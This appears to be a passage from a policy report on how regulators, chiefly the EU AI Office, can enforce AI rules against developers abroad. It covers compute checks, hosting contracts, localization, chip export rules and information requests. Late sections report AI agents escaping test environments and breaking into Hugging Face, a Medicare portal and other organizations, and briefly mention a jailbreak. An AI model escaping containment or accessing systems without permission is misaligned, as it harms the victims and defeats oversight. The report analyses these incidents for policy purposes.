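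These checks would therefore only partly have helped Country D, whose regulator suspected that a developer had skipped its safety tests. A cloud company in B could have confirmed that the training took place and how large it was, but not whether the developer ran the tests. Such confirmation would still help against a developer that falsely reports staying below a computing threshold.

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the United States had begun to adopt a limited version. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. In California, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters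 to check their customers and be able to shut down their training. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which followed a year later, imposes no such duties.

The American chip rule of November 2026 revives part of the idea for another purpose. It now requires data center operators to find out whether a customer is headquartered in China, but not whether the customer is training its model safely.

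Supporters of the proposal acknowledged two weaknesses. Leading developers often run their own data centers or partner closely with the companies that do, so the supplier may be reluctant to report its customer. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted the rules to cover computing power that a company supplies to itself. Developers could also move to cloud companies in countries without such rules, so Heim and colleagues thought the scheme needed many governments to join.

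### The Code of Practice as a company-wide promise

As with binding corporate rules, a whole company agrees to follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, wherever its engineers work. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It commits signatories to write and follow a safety framework and to give the AI Office a report on each such model.

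Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in August 2025. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the copyright rules. No major Chinese developer was on the European Commission's list of signatories.

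Companies have the same duties under the Act whether or not they sign the code, so Meta's duties under Articles 53 and 55 are the same as Google's. A signatory can use the code to show that it has met these duties until the EU adopts formal technical standards, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission has said that it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and that it may send other companies more requests for information. It can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Breaking the code is not in itself a violation of the Act.

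The code's copyright chapter uses voluntary commitments to achieve some of what Recital 106 tries to achieve by statute. Signatories promise that their web crawlers will respect instructions not to copy a site, and the promise is not limited to crawlers in Europe. Quintais's objection that copyright is territorial is much weaker when applied to a company that made this promise. But Meta and xAI, which objected to the rules, did not sign the chapter.

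The code also lacks the features that make binding corporate rules enforceable. No regulator has to approve a company's safety framework before the company can rely on it, no European subsidiary accepts liability for what the parent does, and nobody harmed by a breach can sue under the code. Lawmakers could fairly easily add subsidiary liability for developers that have a European subsidiary. If Marram's Lisbon company were liable for safety failures in country A, a European court would have a local defendant with assets.

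### Six clauses for hosting weights abroad

Suppose Marram sells its model in Europe and rents servers for it from a data center company in country C. The AI Act covers Marram but not the host. A contract modeled on the standard clauses could contain these terms, with Portuguese law governing it:

| Clause | What the host promises | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Location** | To keep the weights on named servers, and pass them on only to a company that signs the same terms | Marram, against the host and any later signatory |
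| **Security** | To limit access to named staff, log every access and encrypt stored copies | Marram, mainly through audits |
| **Audit** | To admit inspectors from Marram and the AI Office | Either, unless C's government keeps the inspectors out |
| **Warning** | To report any theft of the weights, or government demand for them, within 24 hours | Either, once it learns that the host kept quiet |
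| **Shutdown** | To stop running the model and delete every copy when Marram or the AI Office asks | Either, though deletion is hard to verify |
| **Compensation** | To pay people whom a breach of these terms harms | The people harmed, in a Portuguese court |

Today only Marram's rights under the contract would be straightforward. No law requires a developer to give the AI Office rights in a hosting contract, and the AI Office would probably need new legislation before it could enforce them in court. But the AI Office can already press Marram, because Marram must protect its weights to keep selling in Europe. If Marram sold the model only outside Europe, no EU authority could insist on the contract.

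The compensation clause would be much harder to use than its equivalent for personal data. A hotel guest can identify his own booking in a leaked file, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack would have to show that the attackers used Marram's model and that they got it because this host broke its promise.

Arbitration would make Marram's own rights easier to enforce abroad. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. No such general treaty covers Portuguese court judgments, and a court in C would be even less likely to enforce a European regulator's fine.

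### When nobody can or will enforce the contract

Meta and TikTok each transferred data within their own corporate group, so the company that made the promise and the company that received it had the same owners, and neither would have sued the other. The clauses mattered only because a regulator could check compliance. The same problem would arise if a developer's subsidiary hosted its weights, or if the host were a major investor in the developer. Enforcement of the shutdown and audit clauses would then depend entirely on the AI Office.

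A contract also binds only those who accept it. If Marram published its weights, someone could download a copy that circulates without the license and never agree to its terms. Even a person who did accept the license would be hard to find and might be unable to pay damages.

The limit the CJEU identified in data transfers is more serious for weights. A host can promise to resist an unlawful demand, but it has to obey a lawful one. Marram would need to assess C's law as it assessed A's, and would probably reach a worse answer, because an unreleased frontier model may interest a security service more than a customer's conversations. Encryption protects weights while they are stored, but ordinary servers have to decrypt them to run the model. Special processors can hide them from the host's staff while the model runs, although a government with physical control of the machines might still extract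 them. If C's army seized the servers, Marram could sue the host for failing to warn it, but a court in Lisbon could not make the army return them.

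## Requiring data, computing power or model weights to stay in a country

Localization is a requirement that data, computing power or model weights stay within a country. Some governments adopt it so that their own police and regulators can reach the material, and others to keep it away from foreign governments. For example, a regulator that worries about country C's government seizing Marram's weights could forbid Marram to keep them there. Copying matters far more for the second purpose, because a foreign spy needs only one copy abroad, while a domestic investigator can use a copy on a local server however many exist elsewhere.

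### Four kinds of data localization

| Requirement | Example | What a foreign company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep a local copy** | Russia's personal data law, since September 2015 | Send further copies abroad, subject to transfer rules |
| **Store data only in the country** | India's 2018 rule on payments | Process a payment abroad, then delete the foreign copy within a day |
| **Restrict access from abroad** | China's rules on data exports | Let foreign staff view the data, if the regulator approves where approval is required |
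| **Put local firms in charge** | China's licensing rules for cloud services | Supply technology to a Chinese operator |

Russia requires companies to record and store Russians' personal data in databases in Russia. LinkedIn did not comply, and the authorities blocked it in November 2016. The regulator reported in 2021 that about 600 foreign companies had moved their data. Facebook and Twitter did not move theirs, and in 2020 a court fined each of them 4 million rubles, about $63,000 at the time. The servers needed to comply would have cost either company many times as much as the fine.

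In April 2018 India's central bank gave payment companies six months to start storing all data on Indian payments only in India. In 2021 it found that Mastercard and American Express had not complied and barred them from signing up new Indian customers, though existing cardholders could keep using their cards. It lifted the ban on Mastercard after about eleven months and on American Express after almost sixteen. In the terms of the earlier calculation, India made the companies lose profit (*L*), which was worth more to them than the small fine (*F*) Russia relied on.

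China's 2017 cybersecurity law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and "important" data on the mainland. Chinese regulators also count data on a Chinese server as exported if someone abroad can view it. In 2025 they disclosed that they had reviewed 44 applications to export important data and rejected seven. Foreign cloud companies need a Chinese operator, so 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Azure service in China. In 2018 Apple handed its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government and moved the encryption keys to China.

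Most estimates of the cost of such rules come from their opponents. Leviathan, a security consultancy, calculated in 2015 that local firms would pay 30 to 60 percent more for computing if their governments required them to buy it domestically. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, counted 62 countries with localization rules in 2021, up from 35 in 2017. It estimated that a one-point rise in its index of data restrictions cuts a country's trade output by 7 percent over five years. This trade estimate is less certain than the computing prices because countries that restrict data differ from others in many ways.

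### TikTok's data projects

TikTok has tried harder than any other company to localize its operations. Governments in America and Europe suspected that China could make its Chinese parent, ByteDance, hand over users' data.

The American plan was called Project Texas. From June 2022, TikTok sent American users' traffic to servers run by Oracle, and a separate US subsidiary controlled access to the data. Oracle was also to inspect the app's source code. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan by 2024.

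That same June, BuzzFeed News reported that leaked recordings of internal meetings indicated that engineers in China had repeatedly viewed American users' data, which TikTok had been storing in Virginia and Singapore. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up the data of American journalists to find out who was leaking to them.

The Justice Department told a court in 2024 that Project Texas was inadequate, partly because some data would still go to China. Oracle would need three years to review TikTok's code, which had about two billion lines. Congress had already ordered ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. A year later ByteDance gave control of American users' data to a joint venture in which it keeps just under 20 percent.

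TikTok budgeted 12 billion euros over ten years for the European version, Project Clover. It opened data centers in Ireland and Norway and hired NCC Group, a British security firm, to monitor access. Staff in China lost access to some kinds of data, such as phone numbers, but could still view other kinds remotely. The Irish regulator's 2025 fine concerned remote access.

TikTok moved the servers fairly quickly, but the engineers who maintained the service were still in China and needed to see how it behaved with real users. The US government eventually changed who owned and ran the business, which is the fourth kind of localization. A country that stores a foreign developer's weights would have the same problem if engineers abroad kept administrator rights over the servers.

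### Renting chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

Chinese developers used data centers abroad mainly because they could not import advanced chips. Chinese-made chips were slower and scarce, and developers had written much of their software for Nvidia's. Export controls also covered chips bought for Chinese-owned sites in other countries. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company based in China, wherever the chips were going. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese developers.

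US officials first tried to get more information about these customers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made applicants for certain chip licenses list their remote users from China and seven other places. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes much further. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), explained that it wanted to stop companies from getting around export limits through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes the main provisions:

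- A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. By Nvidia's published figures, about 760 of its H100 chips would reach that level, and frontier training uses tens of thousands.
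- Data centers that share work as a single network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading one customer over several linked sites.
- A change of use counts too. A data center that bought chips for a local bank needs a license before it rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold.
- Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

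Suppliers also now need licenses to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

The rule's force depends on data centers wanting more American chips, so an operator that plans no further purchases has less to lose by keeping its Chinese customers. A Chinese developer could also rent through a shell company, and the license requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so operators may challenge them in court.

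Chinese developers expect the chip rule to slow their releases. According to people familiar with the matter, Moonshot thinks the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but one source expected the rule to push it into early 2027 or later. That model was already late, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, so the rule accounts for only some of the delay. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

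Data center operators have lost business too. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour.

Few governments could copy this rule, because few have companies that supply a part every frontier developer needs. A country that only hosts data centers can control those within its borders, but their tenants can look for space elsewhere.

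### Local hosting, export limits and sovereign clouds

A regulator could require a developer to run its model on local servers, so that users' questions stay in the country and the regulator can order the servers shut down. But the developer would have to put a copy of its weights on those servers, where someone could steal it. Google already sells a version of its Gemini model that customers can run in their own data centers, even without an internet connection. Disconnecting a server protects the customer's data from foreign access, but the developer can no longer control the model remotely, as with any downloaded copy.

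An export limit does the opposite by keeping weights from leaving the country where the developer holds them. The United States adopted one in January 2025, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, but it exempted open-weight models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The government would have relied on developers' own records because officials cannot see weights cross a border, though a company that earns money from secret weights already has reason to guard them.

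Sovereign clouds are cloud services that keep data in a country and promise local control over operations. Arete News' *The fight for digital sovereignty moves into the cloud* (2026) reports that governments and cloud companies are building them quickly. They differ in who owns the operator. Amazon opened a European sovereign cloud in Germany in January 2026. Its operator has European staff but an American parent company. In France, the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's technology.

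The difference in ownership matters because the CLOUD Act applies to American companies even when they store data in Europe. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French approval. On December 1, 2026, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that the US government was using diplomacy to oppose attempts to shield data from its laws. A French-owned operator is better protected from American demands for data, but it still depends on Google for software updates.

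A sovereign cloud at least gives a regulator a local company that can switch off a foreign model. Like any cloud company, it would know little about the developer's tests, so the regulator would still have to request that evidence from abroad.

### Data embassies

A data embassy stores one country's data on servers in another country, while keeping the data under the first country's law. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, ten years after cyberattacks knocked out its banks and government websites. It keeps its land, population and business registers there, with protections modeled on those of a diplomatic mission, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper*. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Both countries made these agreements so that their governments could keep running in an emergency.

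Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would let companies as well as governments host data in the country under foreign law. *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government hosts its own data under its own law. In an extended hub, another operator hosts data under the guest country's law. In a virtual hub, a Saudi company hosts customers' data under the law of the country where the customers are domiciled. That country's courts could issue binding orders about the data, and the Saudi authorities would help enforce them.

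CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* notes that Saudi Arabia has not enacted the proposal, which does not regulate AI systems despite its title. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* still called it a draft in August 2026.

Hubs of this kind could reduce the risk that a company breaks one country's law by obeying another's order. If Marram's Lisbon subsidiary stored its European users' conversations in a virtual hub, Portuguese courts could order the Saudi host to produce or delete them, and Saudi officials would help. This would achieve more than the standard contractual clauses do, because the host government would have accepted the foreign court's authority.

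They could just as easily attract developers who want weak law. A virtual hub applies the law of the customer's domicile, so a developer incorporated in a country without AI rules would operate under that country's law in Riyadh. Registering in Singapore could not shield a company the way a flag of convenience shields a ship, but a data embassy agreement could come close, because the host would promise by treaty not to interfere.

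The host country still keeps some control. The Saudi cabinet could end an arrangement to protect national security or if diplomatic relations broke down, and guest countries would then have 120 days to retrieve their data, according to EnterpriseAM. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law expect host countries to want a treaty term that limits each site to its agreed purpose. Lawmakers could go further and allow an AI developer into a hub only if the foreign law it would operate under there imposes safety duties for its model and provides for a regulator able to enforce them.

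American chip rules would also limit this kind of jurisdiction shopping. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts had expected the Saudi draft to help the kingdom obtain restricted AI chips. However, the November 2026 rule applies based on the chip and where the customer is headquartered. A hub in Riyadh that supplied a Chinese developer above the threshold would need a US license, regardless of which country's law governed the building.

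### How much leverage physical presence gives

A regulator's power over data, computing power or model weights on its territory depends on whether the developer can replace them, though supporters of localization often assume that having them there is enough.

| On the territory | What a regulator can do | How a developer can escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Records** | Inspect and copy them as evidence | Keep the revealing ones abroad |
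| **Chips** | Seize them or cut their power | Rent others, if it can find them |
| **Model weights** | Stop the local copy from running | Run another copy elsewhere |
| **Staff** | Question them | Do the work from abroad |

If country B ordered a data center to stop Marram's training run, the order would set Marram back considerably, because a run that size needs thousands of chips working together. But developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model, in case a machine fails. If Marram had sent the latest one abroad, it could resume training there as soon as it found enough chips. B would do better to act without warning and secure the checkpoints before switching anything off. Once training is finished, seizing the machines would take away some of Marram's chips but leave it with a working model.

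Staff and customers are harder to replace than servers. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores after the authorities threatened to prosecute their local employees. India's central bank got Mastercard to comply by barring it from taking new customers, without seizing any servers. Both cases suggest that a state gets more leverage from a company's staff and revenue than from its hardware, unless the hardware is as scarce as frontier chips.

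### Objections and replies

Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that localization raises barriers for smaller firms, which cannot build the same infrastructure in every country. Localization also limits training, since a developer may have to choose between a less accurate model and separate training systems in several countries. Defenders can reply that the EU is one market, so a European rule need not require separate servers in all 27 member states. That is true for running a model, but it doesn't answer the objection to a rule that would force a developer to train a frontier model twice.

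Security is a stronger objection for weights than for most data. Völkerrechtsblog notes that fragmented storage gives attackers more targets and makes oversight harder. If a developer had to keep its best model in 20 countries, the model would be only as secure as the least secure site. Localization can also concentrate data and computing power in one vulnerable place. Drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and Internet Policy Review describes frozen airports and a closed stock market. A rule against backups abroad would have made such an attack more damaging. Estonia backs up its registers in Luxembourg to guard against this kind of loss.

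Localization also helps a government spy on its own residents. After Apple moved its Chinese customers' encryption keys to China, the authorities could demand data through Chinese courts and companies instead of asking the United States for help. Defenders of localization answer that police in a democracy need a judge's approval, and that data stored abroad are exposed to foreign agencies anyway. But that safeguard depends on the judges, and a later government could weaken their powers while the servers remained in the country.

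These objections count most against rules that require exclusive storage or a local copy of the weights. A rule that every developer keep an up-to-date copy of its safety tests and incident records at an office in the EU would avoid nearly all of them. The files are small, they do not contain the model, and the AI Office does not need to be the only one with them. The AI Office would still have to work out whether a developer had left anything out.

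## Obtaining information from a developer abroad

To find out what a developer has left out of its records, the AI Office can request documents under Article 91 of the AI Act and evaluate the model under Article 92. It can then require changes under Article 93. None of these articles lets officials search an office or question an engineer. The developer has to carry out each demand itself, usually in another country.

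### Documents, access and measures

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that a provider must already keep, plus any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. A request must state its purpose and deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its EU representative must reply. Lawyers can reply on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

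Suppose the AI Office asks Marram, the invented developer, how it tested its model. Marram's Lisbon subsidiary, acting as its representative, should already hold a copy of the technical documentation. But if the AI Office asks why Marram's engineers dismissed a failed test, someone in country A has to search internal messages and choose which ones to send. The AI Office can compare the reply with the documentation or a whistleblower's account, but it cannot search the messages itself. Asking is still useful because a false answer is a separate violation, which the AI Office may later be able to prove even if it cannot prove that Marram skipped a test.

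Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, and it may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. They can ask for the same access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can set a minimum speed for this access, so that a provider cannot stall the tests with a slow connection. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, since a developer that saw the test questions could train the model to pass them.

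Distance matters less for this power than for obtaining documents, because Marram could open a remote connection to its servers in country C. Access to "infrastructure" seems to mean this kind of connection, not a right to enter the building. It would be harder to confirm that the model evaluators reach is the one Europeans use. Evaluators could compare its answers with those of the public version, but a model's answers vary between attempts and developers often update their models.

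Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) counts these corrective measures among the AI Office's significant powers. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious concern, so a developer that delays access also delays the order. In emergencies, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if the evidence at first sight shows a violation and there is a risk of serious damage. If the Commission ordered Marram to tighten security in country C, though, the AI Office would again have to request documents to learn whether Marram had done so.

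### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information under Article 91 on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce that article. The letters were headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for ignoring one. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can make it binding. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which a company that does not answer receives a second request and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

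More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv reports that the questions to this larger group concerned copyright. They went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about it. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain:

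- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical access to the servers;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor use of a model after release.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies. She said the AI Office had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, found the office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects providers to have their paperwork ready.

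By October the AI Office was asking about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

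In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

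Fifteen weeks passed between the first letter and the point where proceedings were imminent. This was faster than Ireland's early GDPR cases but slow relative to model development, since both companies released new models in the meantime. Some of the November questions were also about facts that a regulator would want within days of an incident, such as whether any European organization was a victim.

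### How the EU gained, lost and regained Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group that grew to about 200 organizations. The EU also wanted access. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Virkkunen said such access would become mandatory where necessary once the AI Office had its full powers in August.

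On June 9 Anthropic launched two successors, Mythos 5 for approved partners and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, for the public. Three days later the US government directed it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It probably had no reliable way to tell which customers were American.

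Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The government did not publish its reasons, so only Anthropic's side of the argument is available in detail.

The order's legal basis is also unclear. Anthropic called it an export control directive and said the government had cited "national security authorities", but did not name a statute. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The wording fits a long-standing American rule that giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export, even within the United States. On that reasoning, a European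 official who queries an American model is receiving an export.

Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older preview, but ENISA lost access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organizations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). General access to Fable had returned by November, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, which a Commission spokesman credited to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" rather than an order from the AI Office (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

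ENISA therefore waited about eleven weeks longer than the first American organizations, and more than five of those weeks came after the AI Office's powers took effect. Part of the wait may have arisen because ENISA tests models to protect European networks, not to carry out Article 92 evaluations, and because Anthropic was choosing all its Mythos partners carefully. But for at least the two weeks after June 12, Anthropic could not lawfully have given ENISA access, even if it had wanted to or European law had required it. If the AI Office had already been able to demand access, Anthropic would have had to break either American or European law, and as an American company, it would almost certainly have obeyed Washington.

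Other governments can block a regulator's requests in the same way. Since 2021, China's Data Security Law has barred companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. This ban may cover a Chinese developer's answers under Article 91. France has had a similar law for commercial documents since 1968.

A developer's home government can also see a model before anyone else. In June, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before release, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to DW. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power over American developers, but it helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before launch. That arrangement depended on Anthropic's consent and, as events in June showed, on Washington's. A regulator that needs a model for its own safety work would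 benefit from having the home government's written commitment as well as the developer's.

### The notification gap

A regulator can request information only about events it knows about. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

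Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But a Commission official said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU. Benifei may not have known what the Commission knew, or OpenAI may have told the Commission only shortly before publishing. Either way, the Commission depended on OpenAI to come forward.

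It is not clear that OpenAI had to report the incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. But according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a product on sale in Europe whose provider must report serious incidents. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same month, so whether the exemption applies may depend on the exact dates. A contained break-in at a software company may also fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. California's SB 53 would not have helped much either, because it makes loss of control reportable mainly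 when someone dies or is injured.

The Commission might still have a case without the reporting duty. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument relies on the duty to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development.

A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, even if it has a duty to report. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six problem runs in three incidents, the earliest from April, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Anthropic therefore could not have reported the first incident for about three months.

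In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Data breach laws were little use in either case because they put the duty to report on the wrong party. Under the GDPR, the organization that holds the data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. An organization cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed, and the intruder has no duty to report it. When the intruder is an AI agent, its developer may be the only one with a record of what happened. A better rule would require a developer that learns its model has entered someone else's system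 without permission to tell both the victim and the authorities where the victim is, even if the model was only being tested. It should also require the developer to check its logs regularly, so that it cannot avoid the duty by not looking.

### What data protection authorities did across borders

Data protection authorities have faced the same difficulty with foreign companies, and have had the most success when an authority in the company's home country took part. In 2015 hackers published the details of about 36 million accounts at Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people run from Toronto. The Canadian and Australian privacy commissioners investigated together. The Canadian office had legal powers over the company, and the Australians shared in the evidence. In 2016 the company accepted enforceable commitments to both.

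Regulators can also jointly investigate a company based in neither of their countries. Britain and Canada did this with 23andMe, a Californian genetic testing company, after hackers took customers' data in 2023. The British regulator fined it £2.31 million in 2025. Working together, the regulators avoided duplicate work, and the company had to give both the same account. But neither could search its offices, and a breach that is already public is much easier to investigate than a test that a developer says it ran.

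Cooperation agreements between authorities are usually memoranda that allow but do not require them to share files. Since 2006, American law has also let the Federal Trade Commission use its investigative powers to gather evidence for a foreign agency, if the conduct under investigation resembles the deceptive practices the FTC polices at home. In principle, the AI Office could ask the FTC for help against an American developer whose published safety claims were false. The FTC could refuse, and since the *Slaughter* ruling it has answered more directly to the president.

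On-site audits have been most useful where the company has a substantial local office. The Irish regulator inspected Facebook's Dublin headquarters in late 2011 after complaints, several of them from Schrems, and the following year Facebook switched off facial recognition for its European users. The AI Office has no power to inspect model providers on site.

The Commission does have it in other fields. Under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers companies that receive money from non-EU governments, it carried out an unannounced inspection of the Chinese shopping platform Temu in Ireland in December 2025. It has since accused Temu of failing to cooperate and to answer several requests for documents, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The same regulation allows inspections outside the EU if the foreign government has been notified and does not object. Lawmakers could easily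 add that clause to the AI Act. It would work only if the developer's home government did not object, but a developer with nothing to hide might ask its government not to.

### Verifying what developers declare

In November 2026 a group of nonprofits, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations, starting with computing power and test results. The signatories are not neutral, because they want strict enforcement, but the weakness they identified is real. How much verification can achieve depends on the declaration being checked.

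| What the developer declares | What the AI Office can check from Brussels | What it needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing power used in training** | Whether the figure is plausible for a model of that ability | Cloud bills or data center records |
| **Results of safety tests** | Whether a repeat of the tests gives similar results | Remote access to the version tested, sometimes with safeguards off |
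| **Security of the weights** | Written policies and outside auditors' reports | Access records and an inspection of the servers |
| **Number of incidents** | Reports from victims and whistleblowers | Complete logs of internal use and testing |

Test results are the best declarations to verify first, because the AI Office can repeat a sample of tests without traveling, and the developer has to explain any large difference from the results it reported. A developer's list of incidents is the hardest to verify, since an outsider would have to read as many logs as Anthropic did.

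A regulator can change a developer's behavior without verifying every declaration. The large hypothetical firm in the earlier calculation would evade a rule only if the chance of detection fell below about 1.9 percent. If the AI Office checked one declaration in twenty at random and exposed half of the false ones it checked, the chance of detection would be 2.5 percent, enough to make the firm comply. If the firm were sure that nobody would order its model off the market, the threshold would rise to 5 percent, and the office would have to check more than one declaration in ten.

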